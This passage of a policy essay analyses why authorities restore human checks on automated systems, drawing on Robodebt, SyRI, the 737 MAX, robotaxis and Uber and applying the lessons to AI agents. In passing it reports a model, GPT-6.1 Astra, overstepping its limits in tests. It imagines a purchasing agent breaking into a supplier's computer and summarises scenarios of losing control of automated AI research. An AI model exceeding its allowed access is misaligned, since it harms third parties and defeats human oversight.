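*The Fall of an Algorithm* drew partly on the same database, but 60% of the algorithms it studied were abandoned. It selected 40 campaigns with good sources, while Chappidi and Singh counted every entry. Their 4% isn't a success rate for campaigns, since many entries never led to a campaign and the database may not record later withdrawals. But the contrast shows how much the result depends on which cases researchers choose.

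Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who build or oversee AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five that the respondent thought should have been stopped. Ethical concerns were a factor in 81 of the 91 withdrawals in the database, but in only three of these 17 projects. Legal or regulatory concerns appeared in about two in five of the database cases and in one of the 17. Respondents mostly mentioned technical difficulties, a lack of money or staff, and changes in their organization's priorities.

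The survey is small, and the researchers recruited volunteers through professional networks, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Many of the practitioners' projects failed before launch, before they could harm anyone or attract press coverage. Systems enter an incident database because somebody complained about them, so the database makes complaints look like the reason systems stop.

The reasons an owner publishes for withdrawing a system may also be the ones it prefers to give. Critics of Alpaca, a Stanford University language model, objected that it spread misinformation. When Stanford withdrew it, a university spokesperson mentioned the cost of keeping it running.

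### What a collection of successes can test

Researchers select on the outcome when they choose cases because the result they want to explain occurred. Geddes (1990), in *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, re-examined three highly regarded studies that did this in comparative politics, the study of how countries' political systems differ. She tested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to the result, and each time reached different conclusions from the original.

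Collier and Mahoney argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that the problem affects even a researcher who only wants to understand the chosen cases. For example, to know why Oregon dropped its software, it helps to know whether other states with the same software and the same bad press kept theirs.

A collection of reversals can test whether a condition is necessary for reversal, since a single reversal without it shows that it isn't. In the Data Justice Lab's survey, 42 of the 61 systems stopped with no legal action on record, so governments sometimes give up a system without a legal fight.

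If every reversal in a collection has the condition, that is some evidence that the condition is necessary. If only half of all reversals had it, five picked at random would all have it about 3% of the time, so finding it in five out of five would suggest that it is common. But if nine in ten reversals had it, five out of five would happen 59% of the time. Five cases therefore can't separate a condition that is always present from one that usually is.

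A condition shared by every case may also mean very little. Every system in the Data Justice Lab's survey belonged to a public body because the researchers looked only at public bodies. If almost all automated systems have some feature, almost all the withdrawn ones will have it too.

A collection of reversals can't show that a condition always leads to reversal, or even that it makes reversal more likely. For that, researchers also need to look at systems that had the condition and kept running. Robodebt, for example, ran for almost three years despite identifiable victims and public critics. A list of reversed systems compiled in 2018 would have left out Robodebt, and so would have missed the evidence that victims and critics had not been enough to stop it.

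Researchers who know about these biases may still have little choice of cases. Gisselquist's *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* reports that political scientists commonly complain that the guidelines for choosing cases are impossible to follow, and often admit to choosing cases for practical reasons. Robodebt is an attractive case partly because a Royal Commission investigated it.

### An invented example

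To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that authorities reverse 100 of 2,000 automated systems, or 5%. Journalists and researchers document 60 of the 100 reversed systems (60%), because a reversal makes a good story, but only 38 of the other 1,900 (2%).

The literature contains 98 cases, of which 60, or about 61%, are reversals. This share is about 12 times the real one of 5%, even though every report is accurate.

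In general, if *r* is the share of systems reversed, *a* the share of reversals documented and *b* the share of other systems documented, then the share of documented cases that are reversals is *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*). With the same documentation rates, a true rate of 1% would give about 23%, and a true rate of 20% would give 88%. If writers covered both groups equally, the documented share would match the true one. So a true rate of either 5% or 60% could produce a literature in which 60% of the cases are reversals, like the 24 out of 40 in *The Fall of an Algorithm*. To tell which, we would need to know what share of the systems that were not reversed goes unreported.

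The same filter can make a condition look important when it makes no difference. Suppose that half of the 2,000 systems have identifiable victims and that authorities reverse 5% of each half, or 50 systems. Reporters cover 90% of the reversals with victims, because victims give interviews, and 30% of those without. They document 45 reversals with victims and 15 without. Victims affect only press coverage in this example, but three-quarters of the published reversals involve them, so a reader could easily conclude that victims bring reversals about.

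This weakens the test of necessary conditions too, since writers may never hear of the reversals that happened without the condition.

### Why nobody knows the base rate

The base rate is the share of all comparable systems on which an authority restored a human check. To calculate it, researchers would need a list of the systems and a record of what happened to each. Some governments now publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, as the Data Justice Lab was finishing its search. By 2024, 69 were active worldwide, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026).

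*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) combined 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Among the records that gave a stage, 49.5% described systems in operation and 6.5% described retired ones. The 6.5% is the closest available figure to a base rate for restoring human checks, but a government may retire a system because it is old or because a better one has replaced it, and neither restores a human check. Some registers may also leave out retired systems.

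Das and Guha warn that registers don't list every system, and their comparison supports this. The Dutch national register has 1,507 records and a European database has 168 Dutch ones, but the researchers could match only nine systems between the two. Of the registers they compared, only the American one included a question about whether people could appeal.

Systems in the American register are also hard to follow over time. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, tried to trace federal uses of AI from one year's inventory to the next. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, so they compared titles and descriptions. They matched 1,332 of its 2,133 entries to entries for 2025. The government may have stopped some of the other 801 uses and only renamed or merged others.

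Public registers also omit many important systems. Britain's generally excludes tools that officials use only for internal analysis and that don't materially affect the public, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). The EU's high-risk database will list systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control in a section closed to the public.

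Private firms are even harder to observe. Students in Pittsburgh used a public records request to learn that the city had introduced predictive policing without meaningfully consulting the affected communities. Nobody can make such a request to a bank or a delivery company. The evidence is therefore most extensive for public bodies, which face the least competition.

### Checks that exist only on paper

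Lists of reversals usually count a check as restored once a person is back in the process, even though that person may not be able to do the job. Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, criticized oversight policies for this in 2022, and Das and colleagues cite him for the concern that such policies often assume abilities reviewers don't have. In the 2025 federal inventory, agencies reported established training for operators in only 18.1% of the high-impact uses for which they had to answer the question. Some of the shortfall is missing data, since the Department of Veterans Affairs left the question blank for every use.

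The inventory has also become less informative about human involvement. The 2024 version included a question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement, and more than 60% of the answers were no. The 2025 version omitted the question. The 2024 entry for Nediser, a Veterans Affairs system that drafts radiology reports, compared it to a trainee whose drafts a senior doctor reviews. The 2025 entry said that it "always requires human in the loop", but stated no change to the system. Someone counting human checks from the 2025 text alone might record a new safeguard where only the wording had changed.

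Experiments give reason to doubt that putting a person in the process is enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes one by Green and Chen (2019), in which people received the file of a defendant awaiting trial, sometimes with an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that Sele and Chugunova found people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

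*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) suggests that human review can become less effective as the software improves. Face recognition software declares a match when two photographs are similar enough, and its operator can set how similar they must be. At the strictest setting tested, the software wrongly matched about one in 100,000 pairs of different people. Reviewers caught these false matches at less than half the rate they did at looser settings, probably because only people who look very alike pass such a strict test. The study still found human review worthwhile, since even untrained reviewers caught some errors. But more accurate software may require more skilled reviewers, and the EU's AI Act will rely on two people to confirm some face matches.

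Other evidence is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened child welfare calls used their own judgment alongside a risk score. The share of cases they took forward differed by 9% between Black and white children, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites several studies in which people frequently overrode the software's recommendations, but notes that good studies are scarce.

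As with Uber's risk team, the override rate alone can't show whether a check is good. *Data Governance* recommends three measures that would help. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the software's, train on cases where the software is known to be wrong, and have some of their agreements with it audited. None of the collections of withdrawn systems has information from such measures, so nobody can say how many of the restored checks in them were nominal. If a third were nominal in the invented example, the true reversal rate would be 3.3%, not 5%.

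Software can also limit a human check by deciding how much attention each case gets. One of the Social Security Administration's models picks out disability claims that are likely to succeed so that staff can decide them quickly, while others flag likely errors for closer review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how to check AI in public services, argues more generally that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, though it didn't test the reviewers. A person may sign every decision without properly examining the ones the software selected for quick approval.

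### Withdrawals that nobody records

Withdrawals also go unrecorded, which makes automation look harder to undo than it is. The 12 abandoned projects in Chappidi and Singh's survey came from only 28 people, which suggests that firms routinely give up AI systems without announcing it. Occasionally a firm does so publicly, as the payments company Klarna did when it backtracked on its AI-first policy.

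Most of these cases wouldn't count as reversals, because no authority acted and many of the systems had never replaced anyone. They still matter, because a firm that quietly puts staff back on a task shows that it kept enough fallback capacity and could afford to use it. A regulator may also privately persuade a firm to restore a human check, and neither has much reason to announce it.

The surveys also miss cases because of language and geography. More than half of the Data Justice Lab's examples came from North America. *The Fall of an Algorithm* says its English-language searches probably missed cases elsewhere, despite extra searches.

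On balance, these surveys probably overstate how common reversals by public authorities are. Court orders, fines and suspended permits usually leave a public record, while systems that keep running without a human check often leave none and are likely to be far more numerous.

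## Which conditions the cases share

A list of reversals can't show how often authorities restore human checks, but comparing the cases can show which conditions aren't necessary for a reversal. Two more cases, one from Dutch welfare policy and one from aviation, help with this comparison.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It linked official records on the residents of a neighborhood, scored people against secret risk indicators, and reported anyone above a cut-off score as worth investigating. A report could stay on file for two years without the person knowing. Civil society groups sued in March 2018, and on 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life and had no binding effect (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Government analysts already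 removed false matches before sending out the reports, but the court considered this human check insufficient because nobody outside could see how they made the final selection. It declined to say whether SyRI made automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 restricts. SyRI is a borderline reversal because the ruling ended a secretive system but did not return any decision to a person.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashed near Jakarta in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, flight software called MCAS pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly showed it pointing too high. If the pilots corrected this, the software could push down again five seconds later. China grounded its MAX aircraft the day after the second crash. More than 40 countries and the European Union followed before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did (Skift,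 2019). The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, a day after its acting head had said there was no basis for doing so, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). It lifted the order 20 months later, after Boeing had redesigned the software to compare two sensors and to leave pilots enough control to counter it. The FAA (2020) also required every American airline pilot to complete special training before flying the plane again.

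### The cases side by side

In the first ten cases below, an authority restored a human check or replaced it with something else. The last four are comparisons in which companies paused on their own or lawmakers postponed, loosened or replaced a rule. "Time to act" runs from the start of the practice or, after an accident, from the incident that prompted the action.

| Case | Public monopoly | Identifiable victims | Court challenge to the system | Slow domain | No foreign rivals | Time to act | Form of check | Durability |
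|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 22 months | Approval | In force in 2017, unclear since |
| Robodebt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 52 months | Evidence of actual earnings | Since 2019 |
| England's exam grades | Yes | Yes | None decided | Yes | Yes | 4 days | Withdrawal, unless the model's grade was higher | Model built for one summer |
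| SyRI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 years | Withdrawal | Similar profiling continued |
| Uber in Europe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | About 4 years | Human review, by Uber's account | About 4 years so far |
| Trading algorithms | No | Partly | No | No | No | 5 weeks for the first pauses | Automatic limits, plus human authorization in the EU | More than a decade |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No | Yes | No | No | No | 3 days after the second crash | Withdrawal, then software limits and trained pilots | Grounded for 20 months |
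| Cruise | No | Yes | No | No | No | 22 days | Withdrawal, with testing under a safety driver | Until GM gave up |
| Baidu in Wuhan | No | Partly | No | No | No | Weeks | Local withdrawal, national freeze on permits | About 3 months |
| Waymo on freeways | No | No | No | No | No | 6 days | Withdrawal from freeways | In force in early December 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | No | Yes | No | No | No | Weeks or less | Companies' own pauses | Days to weeks |
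| Britain's rule on automated decisions | No | Few | No | Yes | Partly | In force from 2018 | Approval, with exceptions | Nearly 8 years, then loosened |
| EU oversight of high-risk AI | No | No | No | Mostly | No | Duties start in December 2027 at the earliest | Monitoring | Postponed |
| Colorado's 2024 law | No | No | No, opponents sued over the law | Yes | Partly | Never applied | Review on request | Replaced |

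### A public monopoly

A system doesn't have to belong to a public monopoly for authorities to act. Only four of the ten did. Authorities also acted against Uber, Boeing, three robotaxi companies and the firms that trade shares, all of which had rivals. *The Fall of an Algorithm* adds the case of Rite Aid, a drugstore chain that the US Federal Trade Commission banned from using facial recognition for five years because of the risks to shoppers, who can easily find another drugstore.

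It is not sufficient either. Australia kept Robodebt for more than four years, and Jordan's government was still using its algorithm for cash assistance when *The Fall of an Algorithm* was finished. A year after the SyRI ruling, NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021) found local governments still profiling people, some to detect benefit fraud and others to offer early help with debts.

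In these cases, having a monopoly seems irrelevant to whether a human check was restored, and it may have delayed the restoration. Three of the four monopolies took at least 22 months. A monopoly's customers can't leave for a faster rival, which was supposed to make restoring a check easier, but they also can't leave if they dislike how it treats them. A Michigan claimant accused of fraud had no other unemployment agency to go to, so the agency lost no claimants when its accusations were wrong.

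The coding is open to dispute only for England, where several exam boards compete for schools. But Ofqual made them all use the same model, so no school could avoid it by switching boards.

### Identifiable victims

Most of the ten cases had victims whom a reporter could name. But Waymo's freeway incidents hurt nobody, and SyRI's opponents won their lawsuit without presenting a victim. Two writers had joined the suit, but the court ruled their claims inadmissible and decided in favor of the organizations that had sued. Victims would have been hard to find, because the law didn't require the government to tell people that it had reported them.

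*The Fall of an Algorithm* describes SyRI as having falsely predicted that thousands of residents had committed fraud, but the judgment contains no such finding. The description better fits the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused thousands of parents, partly because of a different algorithm. That scandal brought down the government in January 2021. The two cases are connected, though, because national benefit authorities had also used the algorithm from the childcare scandal to flag suspicious addresses for joint anti-fraud projects in poor neighborhoods, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*.

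The MAX case also shows that deaths alone may not be enough to make a regulator take a system out of service. After the Indonesian crash killed 189 people, the FAA ordered flight crews to use a revised emergency procedure but let the planes keep flying. It grounded them only after the second crash, when satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two had the same cause. A single crash can be blamed on bad luck, maintenance or the crew, but that is much harder to do after two similar ones. Waymo's freeway ban also followed a repeated mistake, though nobody had died.

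Victims seem to help get human checks restored, because they interest reporters and make a technical fault easy to understand. But officials must also believe that the victims did nothing wrong and that the machine is likely to harm someone else.

### A court challenge

Opponents went to court over four of the ten systems: MiDAS, Robodebt, SyRI and Uber's account closures. No regulator could suspend any of the four by withdrawing a license. Where a regulator had that power, as with robotaxis and airliners, no lawsuit was needed. Lawsuits therefore look like a substitute for that power. They also look slow, since each of the four practices ran for at least 22 months.

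A lawsuit can change behavior before it ends. Rotterdam and several other municipalities stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the case, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that brought it. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the Dutch employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems after the ruling. Both organizations support this kind of litigation, so they have reason to emphasize what it achieved.

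SyRI is the only one of the ten cases in which a judge ended the system after a full dispute, but similar profiling continued after the judgment. The court struck down only the provisions specific to SyRI, so government bodies kept their general power to share data to fight fraud. Reporters later obtained documents showing that the authorities were still profiling dozens of low-income neighborhoods. Legal experts and the groups that had won the case called the method a slightly adapted SyRI. In November 2023, nearly four years after the ruling, the government announced that it would halt all such neighborhood projects, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024).

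A newer law on data sharing is narrower. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) says the law covers four existing partnerships, which deal with matters such as organized crime and money laundering. Only one of them may analyze the data automatically, according to the official gazette, Staatscourant (2024).

The Australian settlement has lasted better than the Dutch judgment, probably because it applies to more than one program. Australia conceded that an average can't prove a debt, whatever the program is called. The Dutch ruling removed the legal basis of one named system, so officials could continue with something similar under another name.

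### A slow-moving domain

The most surprising result, on the fourth condition, is that authorities acted faster where the machine was fast, even though a check should be easier to restore where a person has time to think. In all five fast-moving cases, they took some action within about five weeks of the incident that prompted it. They took at least 22 months in every one of the five slow-moving cases except England's.

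The likely reason is that fast systems fail where everyone can see them, while wrong debt notices reach one person at a time.

The speed of the domain affected the form of the check. The cases in which a person must now decide or establish the facts before the system affects anyone all come from slow domains. They include Michigan, Australia and, by the company's own account, Uber. In share trading, authorities settled for automatic limits on orders. So a check can return in a fast domain, but a slow domain is close to necessary for a check in which a person approves each decision.

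Boeing's planes and the robotaxis fall in between, because a trained person can take over from a machine within seconds, though not reliably. The FAA's order after the first crash relied on pilots to recognize the fault and follow the procedure, and the second crash happened anyway. In a later review, the FAA required that safe flight after such a failure not depend on how quickly the crew responds. Boeing therefore limited how far MCAS can move the tail, so that pilots can hold the nose up with the control column alone. It also added a monitor that shuts down faulty commands from the flight computers. Pilots also got more training. The draft requirements included simulator practice with several alerts at once, according to AirlineRatings' *FAA releases Boeing 737 MAX draft training report*.

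The redesign strengthened the pilots' check on the automated system and made the plane less dependent on that check. These aims are compatible because pilots can use their authority better when they have more than a few seconds to act.

A critic could fairly object to the coding here, because almost any fast system contains a slow decision. A pilot has seconds to respond to a nose-down command, but a regulator can take days to ground a fleet and months to approve new software. The decision to authorize a trading algorithm is slow even though share orders are fast, and the European trading rules require a person to make that decision.

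### Foreign rivals

Authorities restored checks on airliners, robotaxis and trading software despite foreign competition in all three. So foreign competition doesn't prevent a government from acting, but it might affect how soon the government acts, what kind of check it chooses and how long the check lasts.

Rivalry between countries may even have sped up the grounding of the MAX abroad. *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge*, from the South China Morning Post, presented China's early move as a challenge to American authority in aviation. FlightGlobal notes that people could at first attribute the decision to politics. The American regulator was the last to act, and The Points Guy's *Why the FAA was the last to ground the 737 MAX* points out that Boeing, the largest American exporter, has influence at home that it lacks overseas.

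A more innocent explanation for the FAA's delay is that it was waiting for evidence linking the crashes, whereas European regulators said they were acting as a precaution, before they knew the cause. Canada also waited, and grounded the planes on the same day as the United States after comparing flight data. China grounded them only two days before the United States, which is too short a gap to prove much about either motive.

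Competition more plausibly affects how long the checks last. China ended its freeze on robotaxi permits after three months, and reporters linked this to its technological ambitions. The European Commission cited competitiveness when it proposed delaying the AI Act's oversight duties. The Trump administration described AI as a race when it set out to challenge state laws such as Colorado's. But compliance costs or poor preparation can explain much of the European delay and Colorado's retreat, and no official confirmed the reporters' view of China.

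Foreign rivalry does not always shorten checks. The United States kept Boeing's 737 MAX on the ground for 20 months, even though Boeing was its biggest exporter. A company gains less from a lenient regulator at home when it also needs approval from other governments. Each country decides for itself whether the planes on its register may fly, so an early return at home would have done Boeing limited good. The FAA invited nine other aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls, and regulators from Canada, Brazil and the EU took part in testing the changes.

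Foreign rivalry therefore does not seem to affect whether regulators restore a check, but it may make the check less durable. This is most likely where one government can relax a rule on its own and its companies benefit immediately. Colorado's law and China's permits fit that description better than the rules for an airliner sold around the world.

### Explanations that may fit better

If the five conditions don't explain much, the most obvious other explanation for why some reversals were quicker than others may be the power to suspend permits. Court cases often took years, but California, which could suspend a permit without first proving that anyone had broken the law, stopped Cruise in 22 days and took Waymo off the freeways in six.

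But a regulator must also be willing to use its power. Aviation authorities could have grounded the MAX after the first crash but did not. California's DMV could have restricted Waymo's freeway driving in May 2026, when Waymo's cars first entered closed freeway lanes, but Waymo stopped the rides itself and the DMV did not act until November.

Michigan and Australia are harder to explain. Each government ran its own system and could have switched it off at any time, which is a stronger power than control over permits, yet each took years to do so. Both had an interest in keeping the system running, because Michigan's agency was short of money and Australia's budget counted on the debts. England's government could also switch its system off, but higher grades cost it nothing immediately, and it acted in four days. California's DMV earns nothing from robotaxi fares, and the foreign regulators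 who moved first against Boeing had no stake in its sales.

So a check seems to come back quickly when someone who doesn't profit from the system can stop it. This fits how quickly checks returned in most of the ten cases better than any of the five conditions does. Two American cases from *The Fall of an Algorithm* are also consistent with it. For three years, Arkansas resisted calls to drop an algorithm that reduced its Medicaid spending. Oregon's child welfare software promised no comparable saving, at least publicly, and the state dropped it soon after a critical news story. The explanation still needs a proper test, because it came from the cases it explains. It also doesn't account for the four months between the two crashes, when foreign regulators with no stake in Boeing also left the planes flying.

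Control over territory helps explain why the six companies and industries with competitors couldn't avoid the authorities. A taxi ride takes place in the regulator's city. A share order has to reach an American exchange through a broker whom the SEC regulates. China has no authority over Boeing's factories but can close its airspace to Boeing's planes, and Chinese airlines had 97 of them. The authorities had this kind of control in all ten cases, so it could be necessary. But it isn't sufficient, because a government also needs a reason to insist on a check. Colorado's law would have applied only to decisions about people in Colorado, and legislators replaced it anyway.

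Having a fallback seems to have affected what form the check took more than whether it was restored. Stranded passengers could call an ordinary taxi, and airlines had other aircraft. Dutch investigators hardly depended on SyRI, having used it or its precursors in only 22 of the 160 neighborhood and other joint projects they ran between 2008 and 2014. Share trading had no fallback because people couldn't have handled the volume by hand, and regulators never tried to make them. A court might act before a fallback is ready, as in Arkansas, where officials needed a replacement in a hurry.

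In seven of the ten cases, the system had visibly failed at its own task. The exceptions are SyRI, England's model, which did roughly what Ofqual designed it to do, and Uber's account closures, for which nobody has published a European error rate. The groups in the SyRI case argued that the projects had caught little fraud, but the court rejected this as a reason to strike down the law, holding that the government didn't have to prove beforehand that the system worked. So visible failure isn't necessary, but it probably helps a check last. Lawmakers wrote the EU's oversight duties and Colorado's law before any particular disaster, so when companies complained about the cost, defenders of the rules had no disaster to cite. Article 22 is a partial counterexample, because it also came before any famous failure and has survived in the EU since 2018.

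The last candidate is how much else depends on the system. According to *The Fall of an Algorithm*, organizations found it much easier to abandon a stand-alone chatbot than software built into an important bureaucratic process. When much depends on a system, its owners tend to repair it instead. Several hundred American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. After independent researchers found flaws, the company rebuilt the model with different inputs and recommended training it on each hospital's own data. Trading fits this pattern, and so does Uber, which changed how it closes accounts but still uses software to match drivers and set fares. The MAX was also repaired and returned to service, but regulators first grounded it for 20 months even though airlines depended on it.

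### What so few cases can't settle

The ten cases cover only six of the 32 possible combinations of the five yes-or-no conditions, whether "partly" and "mostly" count as yes or as no. In these cases, a slow domain always comes with little or no foreign rivalry, so the comparison can hardly separate the effects of those two conditions. Uber is the only case that separates them from a public monopoly, because it has competitors in a slow domain. A public monopoly in a fast-moving field, such as a state-run power grid, would also help separate them, but none of the ten cases is one.

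The findings also depend on a few doubtful codings. Someone could count the parents in the Dutch childcare scandal as victims in the SyRI case, since the scandal and the case became public at about the same time and involved some of the same agencies. The highway patrol officer who had to swerve in front of a Waymo car could also count as a victim. With those two changes, all ten cases would have at least some identifiable victims, and having them would look like a necessary condition.

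Response times are just as sensitive to the choice of starting date. The FAA acted on the MAX three days after the second crash, but four and a half months after the first. SyRI was stopped six years after the law that authorized it, but 22 months after the lawsuit. If the MAX is timed from the first crash and SyRI from the lawsuit, the finding that authorities act sooner in fast-moving domains still holds, but it is weaker. It could also be an artifact of the comparison, because the fast cases are timed from a crash, which has a clear date, while the slow ones have to be timed from the day the practice began.

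The cases are also not independent. The same California agency decided on both Cruise and Waymo, and its experience with Cruise may have made it quicker with Waymo. At least five of the ten cases had no public monopoly, and the same is true of a court challenge, a slow domain and a lack of foreign rivals, so none of these conditions is necessary. Only identifiable victims come close to being necessary, and that may be partly because famous cases are the most likely to have them.

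## Whether the conditions will hold for AI deployed under competition

None of the ten systems that authorities checked or withdrew was a general-purpose AI agent. Michigan's fraud software did one job for one agency, while a single model can write code, pay invoices and answer customers for thousands of firms in dozens of countries. The past cases probably apply to AI that makes decisions about people, or drives vehicles, in one regulator's territory, but they apply poorly to agents that work inside firms or that companies sell across borders.

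### When the software is better than the reviewer

Most of the ten systems had visibly failed, but a human check is harder to defend when the software makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software gets 20 of every 100 decisions wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors but also wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions, which leaves about 11 wrong. Now suppose the software improves until it gets only one decision in 100 wrong, while the reviewer's rates stay the same. On average, the reviewer now corrects half an error and introduces about one, leaving roughly 1.5 wrong decisions per 100, more than the software would make alone. This reviewer reduces errors only when the software's error rate is above about 2%.

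Errors are rarely equally bad. Falsely accusing someone of fraud is usually worse than missing a small overpayment, so a reviewer who may only cancel accusations can be worth having even when the software is very accurate. England's government used a similar one-way rule when it let the grading model raise grades but not lower them. People may also want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone to argue with, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies however good the software is.

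AI that beats people at a task can also fail in ways that have little to do with the task, as GPT-6.1 Astra did when it overstepped its limits in OpenAI's tests. If an AI purchasing agent got better prices than any human buyer but occasionally broke into a supplier's computer, regulators would have a failure as visible as Boeing's.

A more serious difficulty is that in all ten cases authorities acted after the system was already in use, and usually after it had done harm. Acting that late works only if people can still intervene after the first failure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry about fully automated AI research, in which many copies of a model design the next generation faster than people can follow. They think people who lost control of such a process could not go back to a safer arrangement. If they are right, earlier reversals are no guide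 to this use of AI, and a check would have to be in place before it began.

### Lost skills and systems that are hard to switch off

A human check needs people who can do the job. If a profession with 40-year careers and an even spread of ages stops hiring, a quarter of its members will retire within ten years. Those who remain may have spent the decade approving the software's output. The youngest will be ten years into their careers, and the profession's members will be out of practice at training beginners.

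Hendrycks and colleagues describe how firms might come to depend on AI without anyone choosing it. AI first handles emails and administrative work, then supervises departments and supply chains. Other firms need more AI to keep up with AI-run operations, until infrastructure and markets can no longer run without it. They compare this dependence to that on the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. Armed forces face the same problem, because a military that removed its AI would be outmatched by one that hadn't.

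The comparison with the power grid is less discouraging than intended. Governments regulate power companies closely without shutting down the grid. Share trading had no fallback either, yet regulators imposed limits that have lasted for more than a decade. When people depend on a system too much to withdraw it, regulators can still impose automatic limits and require approval of new versions. They can also address skills directly, as the FAA did when it required every American 737 MAX pilot to complete special training. But firms would have to pay to keep people in practice, which gives them another reason to resist the rule.

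How early a government acts may matter more than how strong its powers are. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences discusses technological lock-in, which makes a choice hard to reverse once organizations have built their routines and investments around it. His example is railway track. Britain's Parliament settled a dispute between rival widths in 1846, and the American Civil War helped one width replace more than 20 others in the United States. Lock-in can favor a human check, although it is usually an argument for pessimism about AI. If firms build their systems from the start to record what an agent does and to wait for a person's signature at certain points, removing those features later will cost money too.

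### Harms that nobody can trace

Robodebt lasted so long partly because each victim thought the problem was theirs alone. AI could spread harm even more thinly. A pricing model that overcharged two million customers by €4 each would cause a loss of €8 million, but no customer would sue over €4, and few would notice. If the customers used different AI agents to shop, and the seller's model learned from other sellers' prices, it might also be impossible to tell which system caused the loss.

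*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company, called an A-corp, through which the law could hold AI agents liable. That would give a victim someone to sue, but it would not by itself put a person in charge. A company might treat the damages as a running cost.

Jedlička, however, argues that whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less than whom the public blames. In 2024, for example, the authorities in Wuhan froze robotaxi permits over taxi drivers' fears of losing their jobs. Politicians may therefore act on harms spread thinly across many people without proof that AI caused them, though a check based on a mistaken belief about the cause may be badly aimed.

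### Rival states

Foreign competition did not stop governments from restoring checks on airliners or robotaxis, but those governments did not think national survival was at stake. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could change this. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials who feared falling behind might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI. By contrast, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues also dismiss a voluntary halt, because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped.

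Their own proposal relies on rivalry between states to restrain them. They argue that a state which tried to dominate the others through AI would invite sabotage of its data centers, and that this threat could keep all of them from trying. But this restraint would not put a person back in charge of any decision. The threat might slow the most dangerous projects while leaving ordinary military automation untouched.

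### A rule that binds every competitor

Within a single market, a common rule can remove most of the penalty for keeping a human check. Suppose two firms each charge €100 for a service that costs them €95 to provide, and human review adds €3. If only one firm reviews, its rival can cut the price to €97 and still make €2 on each sale, while the firm that reviews would lose €1 at that price. If the law requires both to review, each has costs of €98, and both can charge €103 without losing customers to each other. Customers then pay for the check, and some may stop buying.

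Europe's rules on account closures work this way for ride-hailing companies, as does the market access rule for stockbrokers. But a firm that secretly skips the review now saves €3 on every €100 of sales, while its honest rivals have raised their prices. The rule makes cheating more profitable than it was before, so it depends on enforcement.

### What a fine costs, and what a suspension costs

Uber's case gives some idea of how strong that enforcement is. The fine was close to 2% of the company's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, according to PPC Land, and covered about four years of conduct. The calculation below is illustrative, because nobody knows how likely a company is to be caught.

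If the fine of 2% of turnover were certain, breaking the rule for four years would cost a company 0.5% of turnover a year. If the chance of being fined were one in ten, the expected cost would be 0.05% a year. On Uber's 2025 turnover, these come to about €220 million and €22 million a year. In general, a company that cares only about money will break the rule when skipping the check saves more than *pF*/*T* a year, where *F* is the fine, *p* is the chance of having to pay it and *T* is the number of years the conduct lasts.

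€22 million a year would still have given Uber a good reason to obey. At an assumed €50 an hour, it would pay for 440,000 hours of review, far more than Uber would need for the few closures over low ratings it reported. But a firm in the earlier example saves 3% of its turnover by cheating, six times what a fine would cost it even if the fine were sure to be imposed. Even the legal maximum of 4%, imposed without fail, would come to only 1% a year over four years. Fines on this scale can therefore protect cheap checks, such as those on rare decisions about individuals, but not checks that take up a noticeable share of a company's costs, as close human review of AI agents probably would.

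Uber was also much smaller between 2018 and 2022 than in 2025, so the fine was larger relative to what it earned at the time. Other facts suggest weaker deterrence. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* notes that appeals often reduce or reverse such fines after years. According to statistics cited by PPC Land, the Dutch authority imposed a fine in only 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023, although most cases are surely less serious than a complaint from 171 drivers. And a company that employed someone to click "approve" would be harder to catch than Uber, whose violation CNIL describes as a "complete absence of human intervention".

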